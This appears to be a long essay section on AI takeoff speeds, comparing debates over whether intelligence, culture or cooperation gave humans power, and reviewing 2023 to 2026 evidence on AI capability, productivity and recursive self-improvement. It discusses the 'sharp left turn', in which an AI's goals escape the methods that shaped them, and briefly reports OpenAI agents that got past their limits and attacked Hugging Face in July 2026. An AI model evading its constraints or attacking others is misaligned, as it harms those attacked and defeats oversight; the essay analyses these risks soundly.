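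To do this, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, far more than any person could. Playing that many at one game an hour, day and night, would take about 560 years. AlphaGo Zero could play so many because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and determine who has won. Chollet's point about surroundings therefore remains relevant wherever a machine has to wait for real-world results, as in testing a medicine.

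Yudkowsky also doubted that groups combine their intelligence well. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong young players. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that many brains connected only by speech and writing can lose to one slightly better brain. The game is weak evidence about civilisation, because Kasparov had himself learned from generations of other players and could read the forum where his opponents planned their moves.

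The most useful evidence in the exchange may be about returns to brain size. A larger brain uses more energy, so natural selection should stop enlarging it once the added benefit no longer outweighs the energy used. Human ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, and Yudkowsky inferred that additional brain tissue was becoming more valuable. He thought this was probably because the brain's "software" was improving. But a growing stock of culture would also make a larger brain more useful, because there would be more to learn, so the fossils fit either explanation.

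### What selection was selecting for

According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson with a 2018 essay. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is still fast by ordinary standards. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, whereas at 3%, close to the recent rate, it takes about 23 years.

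Christiano had to explain why humans had become powerful so abruptly if AI would not. He argued that natural selection had never been optimizing for science, technology or accumulated culture. Chimpanzees' survival depended mostly on other things. A few fairly simple changes might have made them much better at accumulating culture, but selection does not favor changes for their benefits to distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even if their group gains a great deal. Once conditions changed and these abilities became advantageous, they could improve very quickly.

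Belyaev's foxes similarly became much tamer within a few decades once somebody selected for tameness. AI developers, by contrast, have been trying to make their systems useful all along. If a simple change would make a system far more useful, someone will probably find it early, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise steadily rather than jump.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo divided this reply into two claims and gave each a rough probability. He gave a 50% chance that some simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that developers continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to their AIs. Christiano's reply seems to need both claims to be true. If they are independent, the probability of that is 15%, though Ngo warned that the claims are hard to define precisely.

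Ngo doubted the second claim because researchers have overlooked important ideas before. Many researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in a 1969 book, but neural networks are now the basis of nearly all leading AI. A neglected idea could also have a larger effect if someone discovers it late, when much more computing power is available. Because training shapes a neural network's details automatically, developers may not notice which ability is missing, much as natural selection had no means of identifying one.

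He also described how culture could become valuable suddenly even if the underlying abilities improved smoothly. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and the skill disappears at the first failure. On average, it lasts for

1/(1 − *p*)

generations, counting the one that invented it.

| Chance of copying correctly | Average number of generations a skill lasts |
|---|---|
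| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Raising the chance that a skill is passed to the next generation from 90% to 95% doubles the skill's average lifetime and gives later generations twice as long to improve it. In this model, slightly better memory, teaching or attention could have produced an abrupt change among human ancestors without a new mental ability. Real skills usually have several learners, so one failure rarely ends them, but accurate copying still matters more when a skill has many steps that can go wrong.

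When Yudkowsky and Christiano went through the essay in 2021, they disagreed about why chimpanzees can't do engineering. Christiano said evolution had not selected chimpanzees to be useful for it. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had not selected people for that either. Human brains evolved for tasks such as shaping flint and outwitting rivals, but they turned out to be general enough to design a nuclear power plant. He concluded that chimpanzees lack generality, and that an AI could acquire it without its developers aiming for it.

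In the same discussions, Christiano and Yudkowsky found a short-term prediction they disagreed on. Christiano thought there was an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky thought it was at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Someone who had given both men's views equal weight should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. This is modest evidence, and one skill in a school competition may not be a good guide to how gradually AI will change the economy.

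### Can invention be separated from culture?

In 2019 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett divided intelligence into raw innovative ability, the ability to work things out from scratch, and cultural processing, the ability to learn what others have already worked out. He thought humans might not lead all other animals in raw innovative ability, and may simply have much better culture.

Barnett argued that AI takeoff might be sudden if a small change in the brain gave humans their power, since a small change in an AI might then make it similarly powerful. It would be much harder for a machine to overtake humans suddenly if their power came from knowledge accumulated over tens of thousands of years. Language models could already learn from human culture to some extent in 2019, so he thought they had passed the point at which a jump was most likely.

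Two years later he put this more strongly. Starting to accumulate culture can transform a species because it is a change from zero to one, whereas accumulating it slightly faster is not such a change. An AI that learned from culture a little better than people do would therefore join the human economy, like a brilliant professor whom anyone could copy, rather than build a separate civilisation.

Under the copying formula, the first step does not always matter most. Raising *p* from zero to 80% lengthens a skill's life fivefold, while raising it from 90% to 99% lengthens it tenfold. A machine that starts with human culture could therefore still gain a great deal by passing on what it learns more accurately than people do. One of Barnett's readers objected that the human ability to learn from culture went from giving little advantage to giving a decisive one very quickly on the timescale of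 evolution, so attributing human power to culture still leaves a sudden jump, now in the value of cultural learning.

Rohin Shah, who researches AI safety, doubted that the two abilities can be separated, because culture affects people's capacity for original discovery. A student who solves a new puzzle with algebra, for instance, is inventing something with a tool that others took centuries to develop. Barnett had mentioned children who grew up without human company and seemed unintelligent. Shah thought the fair comparison was with animals that had also been unable to explore or learn from their parents, and even then he wouldn't have put much trust in the result.

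Shah's doubt also applies to the formula *P* = *A* × *K*, which treats individual ability *A* and shared knowledge *K* as separate. If learning algebra makes someone better at solving new problems, part of what tests of *A* measure comes from *K*. Researchers can still ask what happened when knowledge changed and brains did not, as among the Polar Inuit. But they can't easily measure how clever a person would be without a culture, because nobody develops normally without one.

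### The sharp left turn

In 2022 Soares used the human precedent to warn about control as well as speed. He expected an AI in training to acquire, at some point, skills that work well in many areas. Its capabilities would then grow much faster than before, but the methods that had kept its goals acceptable would not improve with them and might stop working. He called this the "sharp left turn".

Soares's main example was humans. Natural selection favoured people whose desires led them to leave descendants, and among foragers, a desire for sex or sweet food served that end fairly well. People later developed science and technology far too quickly for selection to adjust their desires, and many now use contraception. Critics reply that a species with eight billion members has not failed to reproduce. But Soares worries that powerful systems may stop doing what the process that shaped them favoured,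 and the number of descendants people have had so far doesn't settle whether that will happen.

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, denied that the human case was relevant. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argued that humans became powerful abruptly because of a peculiar waste in biological evolution, in which nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Genes pass to the next generation, but selection changes them slowly. Culture let humans keep some of what they learned, so knowledge could grow much faster than genes could change.

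### Two updates a second

Pope supported this with a calculation. Suppose a brain changes in response to experience twice a second, and a generation lasts 20 years. One person then makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

updates in a generation. Natural selection makes one update to the species' genes in the same time. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of culture, 126,000 updates remain. Pope rounded the first figure to 1.2 billion and concluded that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

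The sum assumes that one brain update is worth as much as one generation of selection. More generally, the ratio is

*R* = *n* × *f* × *b* / *g*,

where *n* is the number of brain updates, *f* the fraction that survives in culture, *b* the useful information in one update and *g* the useful information that selection adds in one generation. Pope set *b* equal to *g*, although he thought a brain update was probably worth more. It could also be worth much less. A generation of selection tests thousands of gene variants at once, across a whole population, while many brain updates record something like where a person left a cup.

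The physicist David MacKay showed in 2003 how large *g* might be. In his idealised model of a sexually reproducing population, selection can add at most about √*G* bits of information per generation, where *G* is the number of bits in the genome that affect survival. If *G* is 400 million, that is 20,000 bits. With one bit per brain update, Pope's ratio then falls from 126,000 to about 6. But this calculation counts only one brain, and if 1,000 people each contribute something different, the ratio rises to about 6,300. These figures are no more reliable than Pope's, but they show how much his result depends on *g*, which nobody has measured.

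He also treats everything people pass on as new. Children mostly learn what their parents already knew, which preserves culture without advancing it. At 100,000 times the speed of selection, culture would achieve in one generation what selection achieves in two million years. Stone tools changed far more slowly than that for hundreds of thousands of years after people began to accumulate knowledge. Vinding likewise points out that the human leap did not come soon after human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Either early people kept far less than one part in 10,000, or keeping that much was not enough to produce rapid progress.

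However, hardly anyone disputes that culture can change faster than genes, and Pope's argument about AI depends on little more than that. He claims that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing power into one large model and use small ones to tune its training, rather than training billions of small models and deleting what each has learned. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

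Developers do train each new model largely from scratch, but Pope thinks this wastes little because each one uses far more computing power than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used

1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

as much as the newest. Reusing all their training perfectly would save at most 11%. Even if the amount only doubled each time, perfect reuse would at most double the effective total, which is far from a hundred-thousandfold gain.

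Pope did not rule out a fast takeoff, because AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out the data they need to learn new skills, for instance by running and analysing biological experiments. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the human rise and easier to study in advance. He thought developers should predict it from what they know about AI rather than from human evolution.

### Nobody knows what started culture

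The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied in 2023 that Pope's account of evolution was somewhere between speculative and wrong. Many animals pass on more than genes. Parents teach their young or let them watch, mothers' hormones affect their offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, which respond both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit thought such neurons could help an animal copy complicated movements. If passing on learning is so useful, and so many species have ways of doing it, it would be strange for a 100,000-fold gain to have gone unused.

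The bees, pigeons and chimpanzees that learn skills from one another support Kulveit's first point. But the amount and kind of information they pass on matter too. A young beaver inherits its parents' dam, but not their experience of a flood before it was born. One commenter objected that without symbolic language, none of Kulveit's examples could convey much general knowledge about the world. Kulveit answered that language is the kind of invention that might appear abruptly and make many others possible.

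He suggested that culture became a second evolutionary process, in which practices and ideas compete and spread through human brains. This process might have begun when people who could already pass on plenty of information happened upon the right thing to pass on. He illustrated this with an imaginary world in which anyone who repeats a certain string of 128 bits gains a magical power. People there could have excellent memories and accurate speech for thousands of years and gain nothing until someone found the string. Progress would then be abrupt, although nobody's ability to learn had changed.

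Kulveit thought the evidence was too poor to rule out that human history went this way, though he did not claim to know that it had. He therefore thought the same evidence could not rule out a similar surprise in AI. He also disagreed that AI wastes little of what it learns, because GPT-4 retained nothing a user had taught it once a new conversation began.

### When one case counts as evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, disputed Pope's conclusion in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. He argued that if human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years, and people had still mainly wanted to spread their genes, everyone would have counted that as evidence against a sharp left turn in AI. What actually happened must therefore be at least some evidence for one.

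In a reply on the same page, Pope put the disagreement in terms of probability. Let *G* now be the claim that some general feature of learning systems tends to cause sharp left turns, and *E* the fact that humans had one. The odds on *G* after learning *E* are

odds after = odds before × P(*E* given *G*) / P(*E* given not *G*).

In Pope's reading, Soares thinks the human leap would have been very unlikely without *G*, which makes the leap strong evidence for *G*. Pope thinks culture made the leap almost certain with or without *G*, so the leap hardly changes the odds of *G*.

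The dispute is over how probable the human leap would have been without *G*, which depends on how sure one can be that Pope has found the cause. Someone who put that probability at only 50%, because of doubts like Kulveit's, would double the odds on *G*, raising a starting probability of 20% (odds of one to four) to 33%. The human case would then count for more than Pope allows, but *G* would still be less likely than not. Given how little anyone knows about how culture began, a moderate change like this seems more reasonable than a very large one or none.

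Mowshowitz also thought the routes to a fast takeoff that Pope described resembled the human route more than Pope admitted. People became powerful partly by improving how they taught one another, and an AI that helped train its successors would be doing much the same. He asked why research would not become orders of magnitude faster if an AI could do a human researcher's work at machine speed and developers could run many copies in parallel.

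### Learning once and copying the result

Pope expects a smaller jump because AI already inherits human culture, while Mowshowitz expects a larger one because machines can exist in many copies. Yudkowsky had made a point similar to Mowshowitz's in his 2017 reply to Chollet. Each new person has to start learning from the beginning, and training one surgeon doesn't shorten the training of the next by much. But once developers have trained a model, they can run thousands of copies that all have the same skills from the start.

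Copying could matter even more if the copies kept learning. Suppose 1,000 copies each learn one useful thing a day and share it with the rest. If every lesson is different, each copy gains 365,000 lessons in a year instead of 365. But copies of one model will often make the same discovery. If 99% of their lessons are duplicates, each copy gains 3,650 a year, still ten times what it would have learned alone.

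Pope's calculation can also support a fast takeoff. It assumes that people preserve one part in 10,000 of what they learn. By the same arithmetic, machines that learned at the same rate as people but preserved everything could accumulate knowledge up to 10,000 times as fast. The real gain would be much smaller, because most of what people forget is trivial or already known to someone else. Today's models also don't yet retain what they learn from their work. But if culture made humans powerful, a machine that could retain what it learned and share it with every copy of itself would have an advantage in that same process. The cultural account therefore fits a slow takeoff if machines mainly add to knowledge that people already share, and a fast one if they begin to accumulate their own.

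## What rising machine intelligence has changed so far, and what each answer predicts, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, AI systems have become much better at solving difficult problems, but their effects on firms and economies have grown much more slowly. If individual intelligence produces power, a steep rise in machine intelligence should bring large effects fairly soon. The other accounts allow for a longer delay, because machines may still lack memory, bodies, allies or a culture of their own. The evidence can't be conclusive, because three years is a short time and people still decide what the machines may do. But researchers have never before been able to watch problem-solving ability rise so quickly.

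### Harder problems and longer tasks

In July 2025 the research institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best system at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer be used to distinguish the best systems.

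The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Early systems may therefore have lost points for correct answers. But even if they had solved every faulty problem, corrections at that rate would explain less than half of the rise. Another reason for caution is that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems.

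METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), except the last row, which comes from its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
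| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in three years is a 274-fold increase, or a doubling about every four and a half months. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. If a job consists of three such tasks and success on each is independent, the model completes all three one time in eight.

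### Twice as much code, and who checks it

Programming is a good place to look for effects, because language models are good at it and programmers adopted them early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for approval. Developers could spend as much as they liked on AI tools, so the paper treats its results as an upper bound for the industry.

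The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. Part of that increase happened across the whole company and may have had causes other than AI. He et al. compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI had raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though both methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. Developers produced about 12% more when they first used AI and kept improving for months afterwards.

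The extra pull requests were larger than earlier ones, and a bigger share of them added features or fixed faults. But the gain was about 44% in repositories started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Older code may depend more on unwritten knowledge, but it also uses older technology, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. Spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold in nine months while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request rose about twelvefold.

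Code review became the slow step. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewed 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure can miss faults that take a year to cause trouble, and none of these figures measures the value of the added code.

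A broader study suggests that much of the extra coding activity never reached users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that coding activity rose by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). At a 180% increase, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before.

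Across whole economies, the effects are smaller still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years, and on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Company accounts may miss some of the benefit, because many people use chatbots for free or would pay more than they do. In another study the paper cites, people said how much money they would want in return for giving up chatbots, and the total was well above what AI firms earn.

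A 274-fold longer time horizon and an expected 1.4% rise in productivity cannot be compared directly because they are on different scales. A task that takes twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard or valuable. But if problem-solving ability were the main thing firms lacked, more of them should have noticed an effect by now.

### When AI speeds up AI research

AI research should benefit from better AI sooner than most other work, because the researchers build the tools and don't have to persuade anyone else to adopt them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes staff who first wrote all their code by hand, then copied snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write whole files. By Anthropic's own count, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026.

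Cunningham and colleagues asked whether this could make progress accelerate without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. In their model, research makes algorithms more efficient, efficient algorithms make models more capable, and capable models make research more productive. The acceleration sustains itself if

*r* × *c* × *p* > 1.

Here *r* is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency rises for each 1% of additional research effort, *c* is the percentage by which capability rises for each 1% of efficiency, and *p* is how much more productive research becomes as models improve. They set *r* at 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, and *c* at 6.5. So *p* has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. They estimate that *p* has been about 9%, based on engineers' reports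 of how much AI helps them.

With those values, the product is 0.585. Suppose a laboratory permanently adds 1% to its research effort. The resulting better models are worth another 0.59%, which leads to models worth a further 0.34%, and so on, for a total of 2.4%. The feedback in this model is already considerable, but each round is smaller than the one before. If *p* were above 15%, each round would be larger than the one before.

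Whether 9% falls short of the 15% threshold depends on uncertain estimates. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year rather than threefold. This would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, so the current 9% would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing tenfold a year while efficiency still only triples, *r* falls to 0.48 and the threshold rises to 32%. The reports used to estimate *p* also vary. Technical workers think AI makes them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic staff put it at about four times. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two co-authors call the paper's estimates very loose and say they cannot rule out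 a long and rapid acceleration.

Even an acceleration in AI research might fade or stay confined to that field. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that step free, training would still need half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with improving algorithms, from broad ones that are useful elsewhere. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but not whether a company has chosen the right product. Narrow capabilities could therefore improve quickly with little effect on the rest of the economy.

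So far, agents seem to help most with the easy improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) start from several researchers' remark that AI can now contribute to research without supervision but picks only low-hanging fruit, and they compare an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had together made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took a person about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models, which could each spend up to $10,000, added little to the already highly tuned program.

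The speed of AI progress may not reveal when improvements start to amplify one another. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), this feedback can begin before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can also be rapid without it. More spending on chips, for example, could produce rapid progress by itself.

### Tools, institutions and delay

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives reason to expect this gap between ability and effect. In it, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. They therefore distinguish a system's capability from its power, and think talk of superintelligence confuses the two. The last 12,000 years partly support them, since people became vastly more powerful with much the same brains. But a laboratory would not make a chimpanzee more powerful,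 so intelligence still affects which tools are useful to their owner.

*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that new technologies take effect slowly because inventing one is only the first step. A review of the paper in Jotwell, an online law journal, gives an example. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. On this view, most advances in generative AI so far are inventions. In slides with the same title, Narayanan adds that testing a model doesn't show whether a product that uses it will be useful.

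Electricity is the standard precedent for slow gains from a new technology. Factories gained little from it for decades, because owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Developers at the company He and colleagues studied likewise needed months of practice to get most of the benefit from AI.

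But slow diffusion may only delay the effects of intelligence. If firms take three years to reorganise around a new tool, their results in 2026 reflect GPT-4, which had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that tests can mislead and that safety-critical industries adopt new things slowly, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Farming spread across Europe at roughly one kilometre a year and still had enormous effects.

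*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection, that even the Industrial Revolution may be too small a comparison for AI. When machines took over work that needed muscle, people moved to work that needed brains. If machines take over that work too, it is not clear what people would move to.

Either delay or a more lasting limit could explain the small effects so far. If the cause is delay, the effects of existing models should keep growing for years, even if nobody releases a better one. A lasting limit would make the effects level off, because the steps AI can't speed up would hold back further gains. At the software company, gains grew over months of use, which suggests delay, but the burden on reviewers also grew, which suggests a limit.

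The argument that tools give people power may also apply to an AI agent that can use them without a person. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can limit an agent's access, monitor it and build in ways to shut it down. Such limits help only if they work, and the limits on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 failed.

One of their predictions has been partly tested. They doubted that AI would do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised about three times as much extra money as professional canvassers. The result is limited evidence against their prediction, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice.

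### Genetic, cultural and cooperative improvement

The history of human power suggests several ways for machines to improve besides becoming individually cleverer. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguishes genetic, cultural and cooperative ways. It examines how AI might get from roughly the ability of a median person to superintelligence. To count as superintelligent, a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and do so perhaps ten times as fast. The paper therefore compares machines with organisations and their stored knowledge, not with the cleverest individual.

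Genetic improvement changes the design of the mind. In people, it has had almost no time to act since the first factories. The machine equivalent is changing a system's code or chips, which developers can do in weeks. Genewein and colleagues think this could matter far more for machines than genetic change has mattered for humans since *Homo sapiens* appeared. If intelligence made humans dominant, this is the most important of the three kinds of improvement.

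Cultural improvement adds to what a mind can use without changing its design. Any output that saves later effort counts, such as a proof, a program, a note or a set of training examples. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved this way by learning from its own games while its design stayed fixed. Machines can copy such outputs exactly, along with a system's entire memory. But a recording of someone else's experience isn't always enough to learn from. For example, a film of a driver braking doesn't show what the driver noticed.

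Cooperative improvement comes from dividing up the work. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm for his food, however many books he owned. Each gain in efficiency frees people or computing power for further specialisation. Communication also limits human organisations, which need layers of managers because no chief executive can talk to 100,000 employees, though an AI one might be able to. But Genewein and colleagues say that groups of AI agents today gain mostly from working in parallel, and that their specialisation is often superficial because the agents are the same general model given different instructions.

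They credit most of the recent growth in human abilities to culture and cooperation, much as Boyd and Tomasello do, but they expect machines to have all three kinds of improvement available at once. This would be new, because human brains could not be redesigned while culture was growing.

Machine researchers may also be easier to add than human ones. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the chip industry now needs 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep up the same rate of progress. They put the growth of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and faster chips, at about tenfold a year. At that rate, a laboratory could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months, though they would still have to wait for their experiments.

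Another obstacle is what Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. A system can improve itself only if there is a reliable way to tell better versions from worse ones, which is harder once people can no longer judge its work. Evaluation is easier in mathematics because computers can check proofs written in a formal language. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with such proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to TNW, OpenAI said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians now have the same problem with reviewers as the software company, but on a larger scale.

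Machines might also be unable to go beyond human concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without ideas such as calculus and electromagnetism. That sounds right, but no individual person could have done it either. The thought experiment is better evidence that accumulated knowledge matters than that machines have a weakness people don't.

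### What exact copying could be worth

Henrich's Tasmania model gives a rough idea of how exact copying compares with adding more learners. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the model's parameters for machines. α is the skill a typical copy loses, β is how widely results vary, and the gain per generation rises only with the logarithm of the number of learners. A population of 616 learners can just maintain a skill with α/β = 7. The table shows what happens to this skill when one or two things change.

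| Starting from 616 learners and α/β = 7 | Gain in average skill per generation |
|---|---|
| No change | 0 |
| Ten times as many learners | 2.3β |
| Copying without loss (α = 0) | 7β |
| Copying without loss, but results vary a tenth as much | 0.7β |
| Copying without loss, but learners choose at random whom to copy | 0.6β |

A population would have to grow by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100, from 616 learners to about 675,000, to gain 7β from numbers alone. In this example, exact copying therefore helps far more than a tenfold increase in learners. The factor of 1,100 assumes that "without loss" means α is zero, which makes the average copy slightly better than the original because a few learners do very well. If "without loss" means that the average copy equals the original, exact copying has the same effect as multiplying the number of learners by about 616.

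The last two rows show how easily the advantage could disappear. If copies of one model varied only a tenth as much as people do, a million of them copying perfectly would gain only 1.4β per generation, less than 616 people with ordinary human variation would gain from copying perfectly. Choosing at random whom to copy removes more than 90% of the benefit, which is a rough measure of how much the evaluation problem matters. Machines may make up for some of this with shorter generations, since a program can go through thousands of versions in a day, but only where each one can be tested quickly.

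### Predictions for each capacity

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If whichever capacity gave humans their power would do the same for machines, AI would become transformative when machines surpassed people in that capacity, and progress in the other five would matter less. The table shows what each answer implies.

| If the decisive capacity is | Transformative AI would mainly change | The main limit would be | It would count against this answer if |
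|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Research and invention, then whatever depends on them | Questions that need new data more than thought | systems far better than people at new problems in most fields still changed little after years of freedom to act |
| Deception and social rivalry | Politics, sales, negotiation and fraud | Listeners who check claims or stop listening | the owners of the most persuasive systems gained no lasting influence |
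| Memory | Long projects and jobs that take years of experience | Sorting useful lessons from errors | systems that learned lastingly did no better over months than ones that started afresh each day |
| Perception and action | Farming, building, manufacturing and care | The supply of robots and the pace of physical work | systems without bodies transformed the economy while skilled robots changed little |
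| Cooperation | Companies, armies and governments | Conflicting goals and broken commitments | one system working alone regularly outdid large, well-organised groups of similar systems |
| Accumulated culture | How fast knowledge grows and spreads | Too little variety, and slow or unreliable testing | machines without human knowledge rediscovered much of science alone, or shared discoveries for many generations without progress |

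Most of these predictions are hard to test because their conditions don't yet hold. For example, the small economic effects so far don't test the prediction in the intelligence row, because current systems have had neither years nor much freedom. Supporters could always ask for a few more years, so the prediction is useful only if they say in advance how long would be enough.

AI changed programming before bricklaying, which doesn't support the view that perception is the defining human capacity. This is partly because text is easier to collect than experience of handling bricks, but it shows that machines can affect at least one valuable industry without eyes or hands. Programming is still a small part of the economy, however. If AI went on to transform research and office work while houses, food and roads were produced much as before, the need for perception and action would look like a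 limit on its power.

The evidence on persuasion is clearer. Machines now change minds better than expert debaters when they can write at full speed, but most of the effect faded within months. The fading may not matter much if the machines' owners can repeat the message every day. But persuasive ability would lose most of its value just as it became common if listeners learned to discount messages from machines, as in the models of deception.

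The intelligence and cooperation accounts predict different results when computing power is fixed. A laboratory could use the same amount to run one very capable model or a thousand weaker ones sharing the work. The intelligence account predicts that the single model will do better, at least on problems that require seeing how a large number of things fit together, while the cooperation account predicts that the group will, provided its members keep their commitments. The agents that attacked Hugging Face together did things none of them could have done alone, but Khatua's pairs of coding agents did worse than a single agent. Which approach works better probably depends on the task, in which case neither account is right in general.

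If culture explains human dominance, what to expect from machines depends on whether inheriting knowledge is enough or they must also add to it. Models have already absorbed more human knowledge than anyone could read. This alone has not made them dominant, and it should have had a larger effect by now if inheritance were enough. In Boyd and Henrich's account, human power depends on adding to the stock of knowledge as well as drawing on it. The more important change would then come when machines could improve on one another's work for many generations, outside the few fields where a computer can score every attempt.

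Every row depends on the assumption that machines resemble early humans, which may be wrong. Suppose power is the product of all six capacities, each scored from 0 to 1, and a machine scores 0.9 on five and 0.1 on the sixth. Raising the sixth to 0.9 would make the machine nine times as powerful. Raising the other five to 1 would instead increase its power by only 69%. Bakshi similarly argues that progress on one requirement of general intelligence can't make up for the lack of another.

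The next thing to transform machines may therefore be whatever they lack most, rather than what set humans apart. If continual learning made AI transformative, that would not show that memory gave rise to the human era. Early humans may already have had good enough memories and lacked something that machines have had from the start, such as a large library and the ability to read it.
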